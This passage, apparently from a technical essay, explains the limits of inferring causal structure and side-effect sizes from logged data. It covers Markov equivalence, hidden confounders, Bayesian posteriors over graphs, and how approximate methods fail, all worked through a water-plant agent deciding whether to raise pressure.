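Verma and Pearl showed in 1990 that two causal graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton (the same lines, ignoring arrowheads) and the same colliders. A collider counts only if its two causes have no arrow between them, since an arrow would make them related anyway. The graphs X → W and W → X share their only line and have no colliders, so they are equivalent.

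Colliders can also fix the direction of other arrows. Suppose the records include grid voltage and water demand, which are unrelated overall but related among days with the same pressure. Pressure is then a collider between them. Suppose also that voltage is correlated with leaks, but not among days with the same pressure. If leaks caused pressure, pressure would be a collider between voltage and leaks, and those two would be unrelated overall. So the arrow must run from pressure to leaks. The pattern also rules out a hidden common cause of pressure and leaks, because such a cause would leave voltage and leaks related among days with the same pressure. Cheng and colleagues call such an arrow visible. The plant's archive has no such variables, but another plant's might.

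### Listing the possible effects

Three variables allow 25 acyclic graphs: one with no arrows, six with one arrow, 12 with two and six with three. Five variables allow 29,281, and six allow nearly 3.8 million. Grouping equivalent graphs shrinks the list only modestly, from 25 graphs to 11 classes in the three-variable case. Cheng and colleagues note that finding the best graph is NP-complete in general, so searches over many variables use shortcuts that can miss it. More data doesn't remove this computational limit.

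An agent doesn't need the true graph if every graph in the equivalence class gives the same effect. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, introduced IDA (intervention calculus when the DAG is absent), a method for checking this. They wanted to know which genes affect a bacterium's production of vitamin B2, so that biologists could test the best candidates, but had no experimental data. IDA first finds the equivalence class, then regresses the outcome on the cause and the cause's direct causes for each graph in the class. The coefficient on the cause is its effect if that graph is true. If the outcome is a direct cause of the supposed cause in that graph, the effect is 0.

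If the plant follows the chain pressure → wear → leaks, pressure has no measured causes, so IDA regresses leaks on pressure alone and estimates an effect of 0.6. In the fork and the reverse chain, wear directly causes pressure, so IDA regresses leaks on both pressure and wear, and the coefficient on pressure is 0. IDA's estimates for the three graphs are 0.6, 0 and 0.

Ni's survey works through the same three graphs with general coefficients, Y = bX + noise and W = cY + noise. The total effect of X on W is either 0 or bc, which at the plant is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If the noise is Gaussian, we cannot tell which is correct even with unlimited observational data.

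The list can still be informative, because its smallest absolute value is a lower bound on the effect's size. If every value is positive, the effect must be positive too. Maathuis and colleagues ranked genes by this lower bound. For the plant the bound is 0, so the effect could be zero. An agent worried about side effects would care more about the largest value, 0.6.

Listing every graph becomes infeasible beyond about ten variables, so IDA also has a local version that considers only the possible sets of direct causes of one variable. It finds the same distinct effects but not how many graphs support each. For example, *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022) describes a case in which one of these sets, with its effect, appears in 6 of 10 graphs. *Minimal enumeration of all possible total effects in a Markov equivalence class*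 (2020) shows in simulations that, with finite data, the local version can also return more distinct values than there are possible effects.

Treating these counts as probabilities would be a mistake, because the probability of each graph in an equivalence class depends on the agent's prior. In the full list for the plant, one graph in three has an effect of 0.6, which would give p = 1/3, and raising the pressure would break even. The local list is 0.6 and 0, which would give p = 1/2, and raising the pressure would lose 0.1 on average, even though the records are the same.

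### Assumptions that fix the direction

Markov equivalence depends only on the independences in the data. Other features of the distribution can also reveal causal direction if the agent makes assumptions about the noise.

One such assumption is that the effects are linear and the noise is not Gaussian. Suppose pressure causes leaks, and both the pressure and the noise in the leak rate are spread evenly over a fixed range. In standardized units, pressure lies between −1.73 and 1.73 and the noise between −1.39 and 1.39. If we predict leaks from pressure, the errors cover the same range at every pressure, but if we predict pressure from leaks, the range of the errors depends on the leak rate. At an average leak rate, the error can be anything from −1.73 to 1.73. At the highest possible leak rate, 2.42, the pressure and the noise must both be at their maximum, so the error has only one possible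 value.

Regression errors are uncorrelated with the predictor in both directions, but they are independent of it only in the true causal direction. In the wrong direction, the predictor and the error are two mixtures of the same noises, and a theorem by Darmois and Skitovich shows that such mixtures can be independent only if the shared noises are Gaussian. The linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, or LiNGAM, uses this asymmetry to recover the whole graph. The asymmetry disappears when the noise is exactly Gaussian, so this method can't find the direction however much data is available. More data does help when the noise is only nearly Gaussian, because the asymmetry is weak but still present. A hidden common cause adds another noise to both variables, so the errors can depend on the predictor in both directions, and an algorithm that assumes there are no hidden causes may still report a causal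 direction.

Another assumption is that every variable's noise has the same variance, σ². If X causes W with coefficient b, the variance of W is b²σ² + σ², which is larger than that of X. The variable with the smallest variance must therefore come first in the causal order, even if the noise is Gaussian. But variances depend on units. Recording pressure in kilopascals instead of bars multiplies its variance by 10,000, which can reverse the inferred direction. At the plant, both variables have been rescaled to variance 1, so their variances no longer indicate which is the cause. If the noise variances really differ, the method can choose the wrong arrow, and more records only make that result look more certain. Ni also cites work by Reisach and colleagues showing that variances make common simulated tests unusually easy for some methods, so good scores on those tests may not carry over to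 real data.

The additive-noise assumption allows curved relationships but requires the same scatter around the curve everywhere. Suppose pressure affects leaks, and the leak rate hardly changes at low pressure but rises steeply at high pressure. A high leak rate is then compatible with only a narrow range of pressures, while a low one is compatible with a wide range. The scatter is therefore uneven when the agent predicts pressure from leaks, although it is even in the true direction, from pressure to leaks. If the relationship is a straight line and the noise is Gaussian, the scatter is even in both directions, and the agent can't tell them apart however much data it has. If the line is only slightly curved, the agent needs more records to detect the difference. The true direction can also fail the test if the scatter varies with pressure, if an unmeasured step lies between cause and effect,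 or if the agent fits the curve badly. Newer methods allow the scatter to vary with the cause but impose other restrictions.

We can't infer causal direction from observation without restricting the models we consider. Ni shows that if any function and any noise are allowed, we can always write leaks as a function of pressure and independent noise, or pressure as a function of leaks and independent noise, and both versions reproduce the records. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) points out that the choice of model class can therefore determine what observational data can identify. The data can identify every model in the class if all are linear with independent, non-Gaussian noise, but none if hidden common causes are possible and nothing else is assumed.

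### When effects cancel

Under the Markov condition, a causal graph implies certain independences in the data. An agent that infers a missing arrow from a missing correlation must also assume faithfulness, the converse condition that the data contain no other independences. Faithfulness fails when one variable affects another along two paths and the effects cancel.

At the second plant, careful operators lower the pressure on old pipes. Pressure adds 0.6 to the leak rate there, but confounding by pipe age cancels this effect, so the records show no correlation between pressure and leaks. Suppose the plant does record pipe age. An algorithm that assumes faithfulness would delete the arrow between pressure and leaks. Because the two are still related among pipes of the same age, it would then classify age as a collider, meaning that pressure and leaks both cause pipes to be old. IDA would list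 0 as the only possible effect, so the estimate would look certain even though the true effect is 0.6.

An engineer would spot the error, since pressure cannot affect the date a pipe was laid. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, note that the difficulty disappears if the time order of the variables is known and no common cause is hidden. The agent then only has to test whether each earlier variable helps predict a later one with the other earlier variables held fixed.

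The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence, with probability zero if link strengths came from a smooth distribution. But near-cancellation can also leave a correlation too weak for an agent with finite data to detect reliably. Suppose age adds 0.79 to the leak rate at the second plant instead of 0.8. The correlation between pressure and leaks is then 0.6 − 0.79 × 0.75 = 0.0075, which is smaller than its standard error of 0.01 in 10,000 records. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 140,000 records.

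Uhler and colleagues measured how common such cases are. They called a set of link strengths risky if any correlation the graph implies, overall or with other variables held fixed, was smaller than a threshold. Even for sparse graphs with 10 variables and a threshold of 0.01, the risky share can be large. It grows with the number of variables and links, because there are more ways for paths to cancel.

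More records can overcome near-cancellation, but the agent can't know in advance how many it needs. For any plant without exact cancellation, enough records will reveal the equivalence class, but no fixed number is enough for every plant. Until the agent has enough, a few extra records can change the recovered graph and make the estimated effect jump.

### Hidden causes and feedback

At the plant that measures wear, hilly ground that nobody recorded might both require more pressure and add to the wear on the pipes. Pressure and leaks would still be unrelated among equally worn pipes, so the data would show the same independences as a chain. But the correlation of 0.8 between pressure and wear could come entirely from pressure, half from pressure and half from the hills, or entirely from the hills. The effect of pressure on leaks would then be 0.6, 0.3 or 0, respectively. Hidden causes therefore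 turn Ni's two possible values into a continuous range, which more records don't narrow if the data are Gaussian.

Controlling for every recorded variable can introduce bias rather than remove it. Suppose an unrecorded staffing policy affects both the pressure and the number of inspections, while unrecorded soil acidity affects leaks and inspections. Inspections are then a collider. If the agent compares only days with equal numbers of inspections, it creates an association between pressure and leaks that doesn't come from either one affecting the other. Cheng and colleagues describe this error, known as M-bias, as a common result of learning a graph that leaves out hidden variables.

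Some algorithms, such as fast causal inference (FCI), allow for hidden causes and report only the causal relations that hold in every graph compatible with the independences. They are safer but leave more relations undecided. In one example with seven measured variables, from Cheng and colleagues, about 50 graphs remain.

Feedback raises a similar problem when the records are too coarse to separate cause and effect in time. If the plant stores only daily averages, pressure can raise leaks and leaks can raise pressure within a single record:

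X = aW + U_X  
W = bX + U_W

With a = b = 1/3 and equal noise variances, the correlation is again 0.6. But setting the pressure from outside removes the operators' response to leaks, so one extra unit of pressure adds only 0.33 to the leak rate. Raising the pressure would still be a mistake, because the net payoff would be 0.2 − 0.33 = −0.13. If the noise is Gaussian, daily averages cannot distinguish this loop from a one-way arrow in either direction, however many days they cover. Hourly records might distinguish them, because they could show which change came first.

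Jin, Lang and colleagues (2025) write in *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* that observational data identify graphs with feedback only up to an equivalence class unless we add assumptions. They prove that the causal links among the measured variables can be identified uniquely, even with hidden common causes, under four main conditions: the noise is non-Gaussian, the hidden causes are Gaussian, the loops settle to an equilibrium, and no two loops share a variable. They defend the Gaussian condition by arguing that a hidden cause is usually the sum of many small influences, which tends to produce a bell curve. A single dominant cause such as pipe age may not fit that description.

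Even a correct feedback graph leaves out how quickly a system adjusts, which a side-effect measure may need. Ni shows that systems adjusting at different speeds can settle to the same equilibrium. An agent therefore can't learn from equilibrium records how long a change in pressure takes to reach the pipes, and it needs that delay for its inaction rollouts.

### What an agent can learn from logs

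These examples reflect the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues. Under this theorem, observations are never enough to answer every question about actions, and experiments are almost never enough to answer every question about particular cases. "Almost never" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. One exception is a model in which the outcome copies the cause.

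More records cannot remove this limit. An agent can add assumptions about the graph or the noise, but it can't always check them. Ibeling and Icard prove that any assumption strong enough to derive counterfactual probabilities in general from experimental ones is statistically unverifiable, even if the time order of the variables is known.

An agent trained on logged data can thus predict the logs perfectly and still be wrong about the effects of its own actions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information such an agent may lack. In the family of models it studies, a rule that answers every observational question can have a fixed length, while the information needed to answer every interventional question grows with the square of the number of variables. This is a worst-case result, but it is one reason why training a model to predict observations need not teach it to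 predict the effects of interventions.

A safety check may depend on the missing information. In another model by Bareinboim and colleagues, half of patients take a drug, half recover, and the records show no relationship between the two. This could happen if the drug does nothing. It could also happen if the drug would raise recovery to 75% when everyone takes it, but the patients it would save never take it in practice. Similarly, the second plant's logs don't reveal the effect of pressure, although randomizing the pressure would.

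## Can an agent trust its probabilities over causal structures?

When an agent can't determine the causal structure from its records, it can still assign a probability to each candidate. The water-plant agent needs only p, the probability that pressure causes leaks, because it should raise the pressure when p is below one third. It can use Bayesian statistics to compute p from the records. But the result depends on what the agent believed beforehand and on which structures it considered, and more records can make a wrong answer look more certain.

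### From records to probabilities

The posterior over structures is the agent's set of probabilities for the candidate graphs after it has seen the data D. It follows from Bayes' rule:

P(G | D) = P(D | G) · P(G) / Σ P(D | G′) · P(G′)

The prior, P(G), is the probability the agent gave graph G before seeing the data, and the sum is over all candidate graphs. The marginal likelihood, P(D | G), is the probability of the records under G, averaged over all possible link strengths and noise levels, with more weight on values the agent found plausible beforehand. An unnecessary arrow lowers this average because it adds an unknown strength, and most values of that strength fit the records badly.

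For linear effects with Gaussian noise, statisticians usually compute the marginal likelihood with the Bayesian Gaussian equivalent (BGe) score. The agent starts from a single prior for the means and covariances of all the variables, called a normal-Wishart distribution, and derives each graph's prior for its link strengths from it. The average then has an exact formula. As Li, Kanagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inference of Molecular Signalling Networks*, write it, each variable contributes one factor, the probability of its data together with its direct causes' data, divided by the probability of the causes' data alone. For X → W this gives

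P(X) · P(X, W) / P(X) = P(X, W)

and for W → X it gives P(W) · P(X, W) / P(W), which is also P(X, W). This property is called score equivalence: Markov equivalent graphs always have the same marginal likelihood.

With 10,000 records and a correlation of 0.6, the water-plant data favour either arrow over no arrow by roughly 10^967 to 1, but the odds between the two arrows are exactly 1 to 1.

If the plant also measures pipe wear, Y, the two chains and the fork have equal scores, so with equal priors each has a posterior probability of 1/3. The arrow X → Y appears in one of these graphs and Y → W in two, so their probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. An agent that multiplied them would estimate a 2/9 probability that pressure affects leaks, and it would raise the pressure. The correct probability is 1/3, because only one of the three graphs contains both arrows, and this is exactly the break-even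 value. A list of arrow probabilities therefore isn't enough to estimate a side effect that passes through several links.

An agent can score all 29,281 graphs on five variables, but *Towards Scalable Bayesian Learning of Causal DAGs* (Viinikka, Pensar and colleagues, 2020) puts the practical limit for exact methods at about 25 variables. Beyond that, programs sample graphs using a Markov chain. The program proposes a small change to the current graph, such as reversing an arrow, then accepts or rejects the change using a rule that makes the chain visit each graph in proportion to its posterior probability. These chains can get stuck near a graph that is more probable than its neighbours, even when graphs elsewhere are more probable still.

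One remedy is to sample causal orderings of the variables and then draw graphs that fit them, but this favours graphs that fit many orderings. With pipe wear measured, the fork fits two orderings and each chain fits one. If the program treats orderings as equally likely, the fork gets a probability of 1/2 and each chain 1/4. p falls from 1/3 to 1/4, and raising the pressure appears to gain 0.05 on average. Viinikka and colleagues avoid this bias by sampling layers. The first layer holds the variables without causes, and every later variable has at least one direct cause in the layer just before its own. Each graph has exactly one such layering. To save time, their method considers only a short list of candidate causes for each variable, so it can miss part of the posterior if a list is poor. Work on faster samplers continues, for example in *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (2025) and *Generalizing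 Metropolis-Hastings for DAG Sampling* (2026).

For each sampled graph, the agent draws link strengths, multiplies them along each directed path from cause to effect, and adds the products. When the plant measures only pressure and leaks, half of the draws are close to 0.6 and the other half are exactly 0. Their mean, about 0.3, is the structure-averaged estimate, which weights each structure's estimate by its posterior probability. Neither structure predicts a side effect of that size.

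### When the prior decides

The even split between the two arrows comes from the BGe prior, and another prior would give a different split. Lungu, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *The relative value of interventional and observational samples*, worked out what happens with unlimited observational records of two variables. Suppose pressure really does cause leaks, effects are linear, the noise is Gaussian with unknown variances, and the agent starts with equal probabilities for the candidate graphs. Then

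P(X → W | records) → 1 / (1 + r)

where r is a ratio of prior densities. The numerator is the density that the agent's prior for W → X gives to the true distribution of pressure and leaks, and the denominator is the density that its prior for X → W gives to the same distribution.

With many records, only a tiny range of variances and correlations fits the data. Each graph's marginal likelihood is then roughly its prior density in that range times a factor for how well the range fits. The two graphs can produce the same distributions, so this factor cancels when they are compared, leaving only the prior densities. More records narrow the range but leave r unchanged.

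In the water-plant example, fitting the records under either arrow requires a slope of 0.6, a variance of 1 for the cause and a noise variance of 0.64. The ratio r therefore compares how plausible the agent found those numbers under each arrow. Suppose its beliefs about the variances were the same in both cases, and only the range of its guesses about the slope differed. These guesses can include slopes above 1 because the agent made them before knowing how much pressure and leaks vary.

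| Slope range if pressure causes leaks | Slope range if leaks cause pressure | r | p | Estimated side effect | Expected net payoff of raising the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0 to 9 | 0 to 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.06 | +0.14 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 | 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.45 | −0.25 |

The agent in the second row started out most worried about pressure. It thought that if pressure caused leaks at all, one unit would add 4.5 units of leakage on average. But it spread its guesses so widely that it gave little weight to slopes near 0.6, so the records lowered its probability that pressure causes leaks at all. It ended up estimating a side effect of 0.06 and raised the pressure. The decision changes at r = 2, and the agent could not learn from any amount of logged data which side of 2 it should be on.

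Both structures produce the same records, so a posterior above one half is not evidence for an arrow here. The agent in the third row would settle on p = 0.75 even at a plant where leaks cause pressure. In one simulation by Lungu and colleagues, the posterior settled in favour of the wrong direction. With more variables, the posterior concentrates on the true equivalence class, but the prior still determines how the probability is divided within it.

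The agent could require r = 1. If its beliefs about the cause are independent of its beliefs about the mechanism, the normal-Wishart prior behind the BGe score is the only one that guarantees this. Requiring r = 1 is a reasonable way to express that the data don't reveal the causal direction. But the resulting p of 0.5 is a convention, not a measure of how often pressure causes leaks in real plants. An engineer who knows how pipes fail may have good reasons to choose another value. Then p expresses the engineer's knowledge, and anyone checking it should examine the prior rather than count the records.

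### When posteriors find the truth

Stronger assumptions can make the same kind of calculation reliable. In *Bayesian causal discovery*, Lungu, Shaska and colleagues (2025) studied linear models in which every variable has Gaussian noise of the same, known variance. In these models, the posterior probability of the true graph tends to 1 as the number of records grows. If no arrow could be added to the true graph without creating a cycle, the total probability of the other graphs shrinks exponentially with the number of records.

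Suppose, for example, that both noise variances are 1 in raw units and each unit of pressure adds 0.75 to the leak rate, which again gives a correlation of 0.6. The remaining doubt about the direction then shrinks roughly as e^(−0.1N), so 100 records would leave it at about 1 in 25,000. But as with other methods that assume equal variances, the posterior can concentrate just as strongly on the wrong arrow if that assumption is false.

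If the true graph has room for another arrow, doubt about the graph can't shrink faster than 1/√N, where N is the number of records. At 10,000 records, 1/√N is 1%. An extra arrow of almost zero strength fits the data nearly as well as no arrow, so ruling it out takes many records. A simulation of such a graph used 15 million. This slowness is mostly harmless for estimating side effects, because the leftover probability belongs to arrows with estimated strengths close to zero. In the 2026 paper on two variables, the same slow rate holds when the variables are unrelated, even with unknown noise variances. Records can therefore show that two variables have no link, but not which direction an existing link runs.

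Non-Gaussian noise can also distinguish between causal directions, and Bayesian versions of LiNGAM use this noise to compute posteriors. Experimental records distinguish the directions too, and with them the posterior for a real link concentrates exponentially fast.

### More data, and a more certain false arrow

These results all assume that the true structure is among the candidates. Many methods consider only graphs over the measured variables, so they leave out hidden common causes such as pipe age. In *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?*, Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova (2026) studied how this omission affects the posterior, using models in which a hidden cause affects two measured variables that have no arrow between them.

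To see when the score favours a false arrow, compare two graphs that are identical except that one adds an arrow from k to j. The BGe score is a product of one factor per variable, so everything cancels except the factor for j. With N records, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood changes by about

Δ = (N/2) · log(1/(1 − ρ²)) − (1/2) · log N

where ρ is the correlation between the two variables with the other recorded causes of j held fixed. The first term measures how much better the graph fits with the arrow, and the second is the cost of one more unknown strength. The false arrow wins when Δ is positive, which happens when

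ρ² > 1 − N^(−1/N), or approximately ρ > √(log N / N).

This threshold is 0.21 with 100 records and 0.04 with 5,000. For the 10,000 records in the water-plant archive it is 0.03.

More data makes the false arrow more likely because the first term grows in proportion to N, while the second grows only with its logarithm. If a hidden cause produces a correlation of 0.1, the odds are about 6 to 1 against the false arrow at 100 records, about 5 to 1 in its favour at 1,000, and more than 10^19 to 1 in its favour at 10,000. The score is correctly detecting a weak but real correlation, so I would not call this paradoxical, as Ghosh and colleagues do. The mistake arises because the candidate structures allow no explanation for the correlation except an arrow.

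Suppose pipe age causes both pressure and leaks at the plant, so raising the pressure has no side effect. The correlation of 0.6 is twenty times the threshold, so the agent rules out the graph with no arrow. That graph is the only candidate that correctly shows no causal link between pressure and leaks. With the BGe prior, the agent divides its probability equally between X → W and W → X and estimates a side effect of 0.3.

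Measuring another variable can make this worse. Suppose the plant starts recording soil acidity, which corrodes pipes. Acidity and pressure are unrelated overall but related among days with the same leak rate, so the leak rate looks like an effect of both, or a collider. The best-scoring graph has arrows from acidity and pressure to leaks. The next best are the six graphs with an arrow between every pair of variables, each with roughly 1/√10,000, or 1%, of its weight. The agent now gives the false arrow from pressure to leaks a probability of about 97%, and its estimated side effect rises from 0.3 to 0.58. The FCI algorithm, which allows for hidden causes, would conclude only that leaks do not cause pressure.

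Ghosh and colleagues find that the score generally favours a false arrow pointing towards whichever variable is better explained by its recorded causes. If the plant had recorded water demand instead of soil acidity, the false arrow would run from leaks to pressure, because demand affects pressure. The agent would then estimate a side effect of almost 0, which is correct at this plant, but it would base that estimate on the wrong causal structure.

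### Silent and noisy failure

The acidity example is what Ghosh and colleagues call a silent failure, in which the posterior gives high probabilities to both the false arrow and the true arrows around it. In a noisy failure, the posterior also contains the false arrow but gives low probabilities to the true arrows nearby, which the user can at least take as a warning. The type of failure depends on the colliders near the confounded pair, because colliders fix the directions of arrows. The posterior stays concentrated if the false arrow keeps or creates colliders, since few graphs are then equivalent to the best one, and spreads out if the false arrow destroys them. For example, when pressure and leaks both wear the pipes, wear is a collider and the data identify both arrows. If pipe age also affects both pressure and leaks, the false arrow between them leaves every pair among pressure, leaks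 and wear connected. Six graphs then fit equally well, and the probability of each true arrow falls to one half.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this on random five-variable graphs, which are small enough that they could compute the exact posterior by listing every graph. For each of four collider patterns, they chose 20 combinations of a graph and a confounded pair, and generated ten datasets of 5,000 records for each. They compared datasets without a hidden cause to datasets in which a hidden cause acted on both variables in the pair with a coefficient of 0.8. Entropy measures how widely the posterior is spread. It is 0 when one graph has all the probability, and a value of 1.72 corresponds to about six equally likely graphs.

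| Colliders near the confounded pair | Failure | Entropy, without → with the hidden cause | Mean probability of true arrows | Probability of the false arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present, and the false arrow can keep or add to them | Silent | 1.72 → 1.67 | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.02 → 0.83 |
| Present, and the false arrow reduces them | Noisy | 1.72 → 2.90 | 0.85 → 0.62 | 0.08 → 0.61 |
| Absent, and the false arrow can create some | Silent | 2.81 → 2.29 | 0.54 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.89 |
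| Absent, and the false arrow creates none | Noisy | 2.86 → 2.80 | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.03 → 0.69 |

In the first row, the false arrow's probability rises from almost zero to nearly that of the true arrows, while entropy hardly changes. In the third row, the posterior probability of the true arrows even increases, as in the acidity example.

The noisy failures are also harder to notice than their name suggests. Entropy hardly changes in the last row either, because it was already high. An agent can't compare its posterior with the one it would have had without the hidden cause. An entropy of 2.8 could come from a sound posterior on a graph with few colliders or from a corrupted posterior, so the agent can't detect the failure from entropy alone.

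A drop in entropy isn't reliable evidence that an agent has found the right graph either. In one silent case, the researchers made the hidden cause gradually stronger. Entropy rose until the graphs with and without the false arrow fitted about equally well, then fell as the posterior settled on those with the false arrow. With larger samples, entropy peaked at a weaker hidden cause. An agent that keeps collecting records from the same plant could therefore see its uncertainty rise and then fall, and mistake the fall for learning the truth.

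The study covers linear models with Gaussian noise and a single hidden cause acting on two variables. That cause was strong, and its coefficient of 0.8 produces a correlation of about 0.39 when other causes are held fixed, nearly ten times the threshold. But the formula implies that a coefficient of about 0.21 would be enough to reach the threshold with 5,000 records.

### Putting hidden causes in the model

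The agent could include hidden causes among its candidates. FCI allows for hidden causes but doesn't give probabilities, while some Bayesian methods assign probabilities to graphs that mark which pairs of variables share a hidden cause. Jin and colleagues' method also estimates the number of hidden causes, using a sampler that jumps between models with different numbers of them.

This corrects the false arrow, because the agent now has another way to explain the correlation, but it requires new assumptions. Jin and colleagues assume that there are fewer hidden causes than measured variables, that each hidden cause affects at least two measured variables, and that no two hidden causes affect exactly the same ones. They also still assume non-Gaussian noise, which the water plant doesn't have.

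Without such help, the richer model has the same weakness as the choice between two arrows. Suppose the agent allows pressure to add b to the leak rate while hidden causes contribute c to the covariance between pressure and leaks. The records show only that b + c = 0.6. If the agent's priors for b and c are independent bell curves centred on 0, its estimate of the side effect tends to

0.6 / (1 + r)

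where r is now the prior variance of c divided by the prior variance of b. Values of 1, 9 and 1/3 give 0.3, 0.06 and 0.45 again. The agent is no longer certain of a false arrow, but its estimate again depends on its prior, however many records it has. Even so, this is an improvement for anyone overseeing the agent, because the posterior now shows a wide range of possible effects instead of a single confident answer.

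Li and colleagues study signalling networks in cells, where researchers rarely measure every relevant molecule. They point out that an ordinary posterior becomes certain with enough data even when every candidate graph is wrong, so they instead score each mixture of graphs by how well the mixture as a whole predicts the records. If no single graph predicts well, the best mixture contains several graphs, and some doubt remains no matter how much data is collected. This can help when hidden causes or curved relationships leave a pattern that no candidate reproduces. It would not expose pipe age at the water plant, because the graph X → W reproduces the records of pressure and leaks perfectly.

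Ghosh and colleagues note that nobody can test in practice whether a dataset leaves out a common cause. They suggest using partial knowledge of the domain. An engineer who suspects that something unrecorded affects both pressure and leaks can tell the agent to distrust any arrow between them, even without knowing what the hidden cause is.

### When the algorithm gets the probabilities wrong

With many variables or curved relationships, an agent usually has to approximate its posterior, and the approximation can be wrong even when the prior and the list of candidate graphs are fine. *CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a problem with a known answer. The problem has three variables with Gaussian noise, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with each of the others. Six graphs fit this distribution, one for each ordering of the variables, so with a symmetric prior the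 correct probability of each is 1/6.

The variables are pressure, wear and leaks. If pressure rises by one unit, the leak rate stays the same in three of the six graphs, rises by 0.5 in two and by 0.33 in one. The correct posterior therefore gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the average effect is 0.22.

Han and colleagues tested three methods on 1,000 records. DECI (deep end-to-end causal inference) uses neural networks to fit a distribution over graphs. DiBS (differentiable Bayesian structure learning) gradually adjusts a small set of sampled graphs (20 in this test) and their link strengths until they approximate the posterior. CAFE, the team's own method, is a transformer pretrained on simulated causal problems. It predicts the distribution of outcomes directly, without estimating a graph.

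DECI put 48.42% of its probability on the chain from pressure to wear to leaks and 45.02% on the chain from leaks to pressure to wear. Neither chain is among the six compatible graphs, so DECI put 93.44% of its probability on graphs that can't produce the data. The first chain, for instance, implies a correlation of 0.25 between pressure and leaks, but the true value is 0.5. With 1,000 records, the formula for Δ gives odds of about 10^24 to 1 in favour of adding the missing arrow. Han and colleagues suggest that DECI's bias towards graphs with few arrows may have contributed to the error. With linear effects, the first chain gives a side effect of 0.25 and the second gives 0, so together they contribute only about 0.12 to the average, roughly half the correct value.

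DiBS did better on the average outcome but worse on the uncertainty:

| Method | Error in the posterior mean | Error in the posterior variance | Distance from the correct distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECI | 0.235 | 0.101 | 0.082 |
| DiBS | 0.142 | 0.175 | 0.034 |
| CAFE | 0.094 | 0.055 | 0.018 |

In the examples the team examined, DiBS gave too much probability to the likeliest outcomes and too little to the alternatives. An agent that used it to limit side effects could estimate the average outcome fairly accurately and still underestimate the chance of an unlikely but harmful one. DiBS also took more than 13 hours on a simulated production line with 53 measured variables, while CAFE took about 0.12 seconds, not counting its pretraining.

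The comparison somewhat favours CAFE, because its training problems used all orderings equally often and the correct answer assumes the same symmetry. That advantage doesn't explain DECI's failure, since the data rule out its two main graphs. The failure is also striking because three variables allow only 25 graphs, and an agent that assumed linear effects and Gaussian noise could have scored them all exactly. Checking an approximate method on a problem this small takes little effort, although passing the check wouldn't prove that the method works on 53 variables.

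CAFE also has drawbacks. With only 50 records, its errors in the mean and variance were 0.464 and 0.558. It doesn't produce a graph that an overseer could check for suspicious arrows. Its training problems had no hidden causes. It still predicted well on the simulated production line, which had 104 unmeasured variables, but that test didn't measure whether its uncertainty was justified.

In a pretrained method like this, the training problems act as the prior. Han and colleagues retrained CAFE using only problems in which the treatment directly affects the outcome and nothing else. They then tested it on data in which the outcome causes the treatment, so changing the treatment should not affect the outcome. The original model's error was 0.00, and the retrained model's was 1.20. A water-plant agent trained this way would never have seen a case in which leaks affect pressure, and could blame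 the pumps for leaks they did not cause.

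## Is an estimate averaged over structures stable?

An agent that can't tell which causal structure is true can average the side effect over all the candidates, weighting each by its posterior probability. This makes the estimate less sensitive to very small changes in the records, because it no longer depends on a single structure. But ordinary differences between archives can still move the average across most of its range.

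For the water plant, disagreement between the structures contributes p(1 − p) × 0.6² to the variance in Ni's formula, where p is the probability that pressure causes leaks. At p = 0.5 that is 0.09, while uncertainty about the slope adds only 0.000032. A conventional 95% interval around the structure-averaged estimate of 0.3 then runs from −0.29 to 0.89, and almost every value in it is impossible. Ni also describes a method that computes a separate interval for each causal order the data do not reject, pools the intervals, and adds 0 if any of those orders puts the outcome before the action. For the plant, this would give either 0 or a value between 0.58 and 0.62. But a side-effect penalty needs a single number, so the agent still has to choose how to reduce these possibilities to one.

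### When a few records carry the estimate

In *Two Layers of Instability in Causal Estimation*, Bellot (2026) distinguishes two reasons a causal estimate can jump. The first applies even when the agent knows the causal graph and the data identify the effect.

Suppose the plant records pipe age and whether a pipe burst each day. Half of its 10,000 records come from old pipes, and operators used high pressure on only 5 of those 5,000 days. To estimate how often pipes would burst if it always used high pressure, the agent averages the high-pressure burst rates for new and old pipes. If a pipe had burst on one more of those five days, the rate for old pipes would rise by 0.2 and the overall estimate by 0.1.

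Bellot gives a general lower bound for this sensitivity. If the data distribution can shift by δ, the effect of setting X to x can shift by at least the order of

K · δ · max over z of 1/P(x | z)

Here δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. K is the largest possible size of the outcome, and P(x | z) is how often the action x occurred in circumstances z. At the plant, changing one record gives δ = 0.0001, K = 1, and pressure was high on one in 1,000 old-pipe days, so the formula also gives 0.1.

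Predictions are much more stable. If operators used high pressure on half of the new-pipe days, the archive has 2,505 high-pressure days, and changing one record moves their burst rate by only 0.0004. Bellot ranks effects that are identifiable despite hidden common causes as the least stable, then effects without hidden common causes, then plain predictions. The proof only ranks lower bounds on the instability, so it doesn't quite establish this ranking, but a simulation of 35 settings gave the same order.

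This fragility limits how reliable any estimator can be. An estimator is consistent if, at each plant, enough records bring it close to the truth. It is uniformly consistent if one sample size is enough for every plant in the class. As Bellot recounts, James Robins and colleagues showed in 2003 that in sufficiently rich classes of causal graphs there may be no uniformly consistent estimator of an effect, and no valid confidence interval, even if the effect is identifiable. The near-cancellation at the second plant is a simple example. If the leftover correlation were a tenth as large, detecting it would take 14 million records instead of 140,000.

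### Selecting a structure or averaging over them

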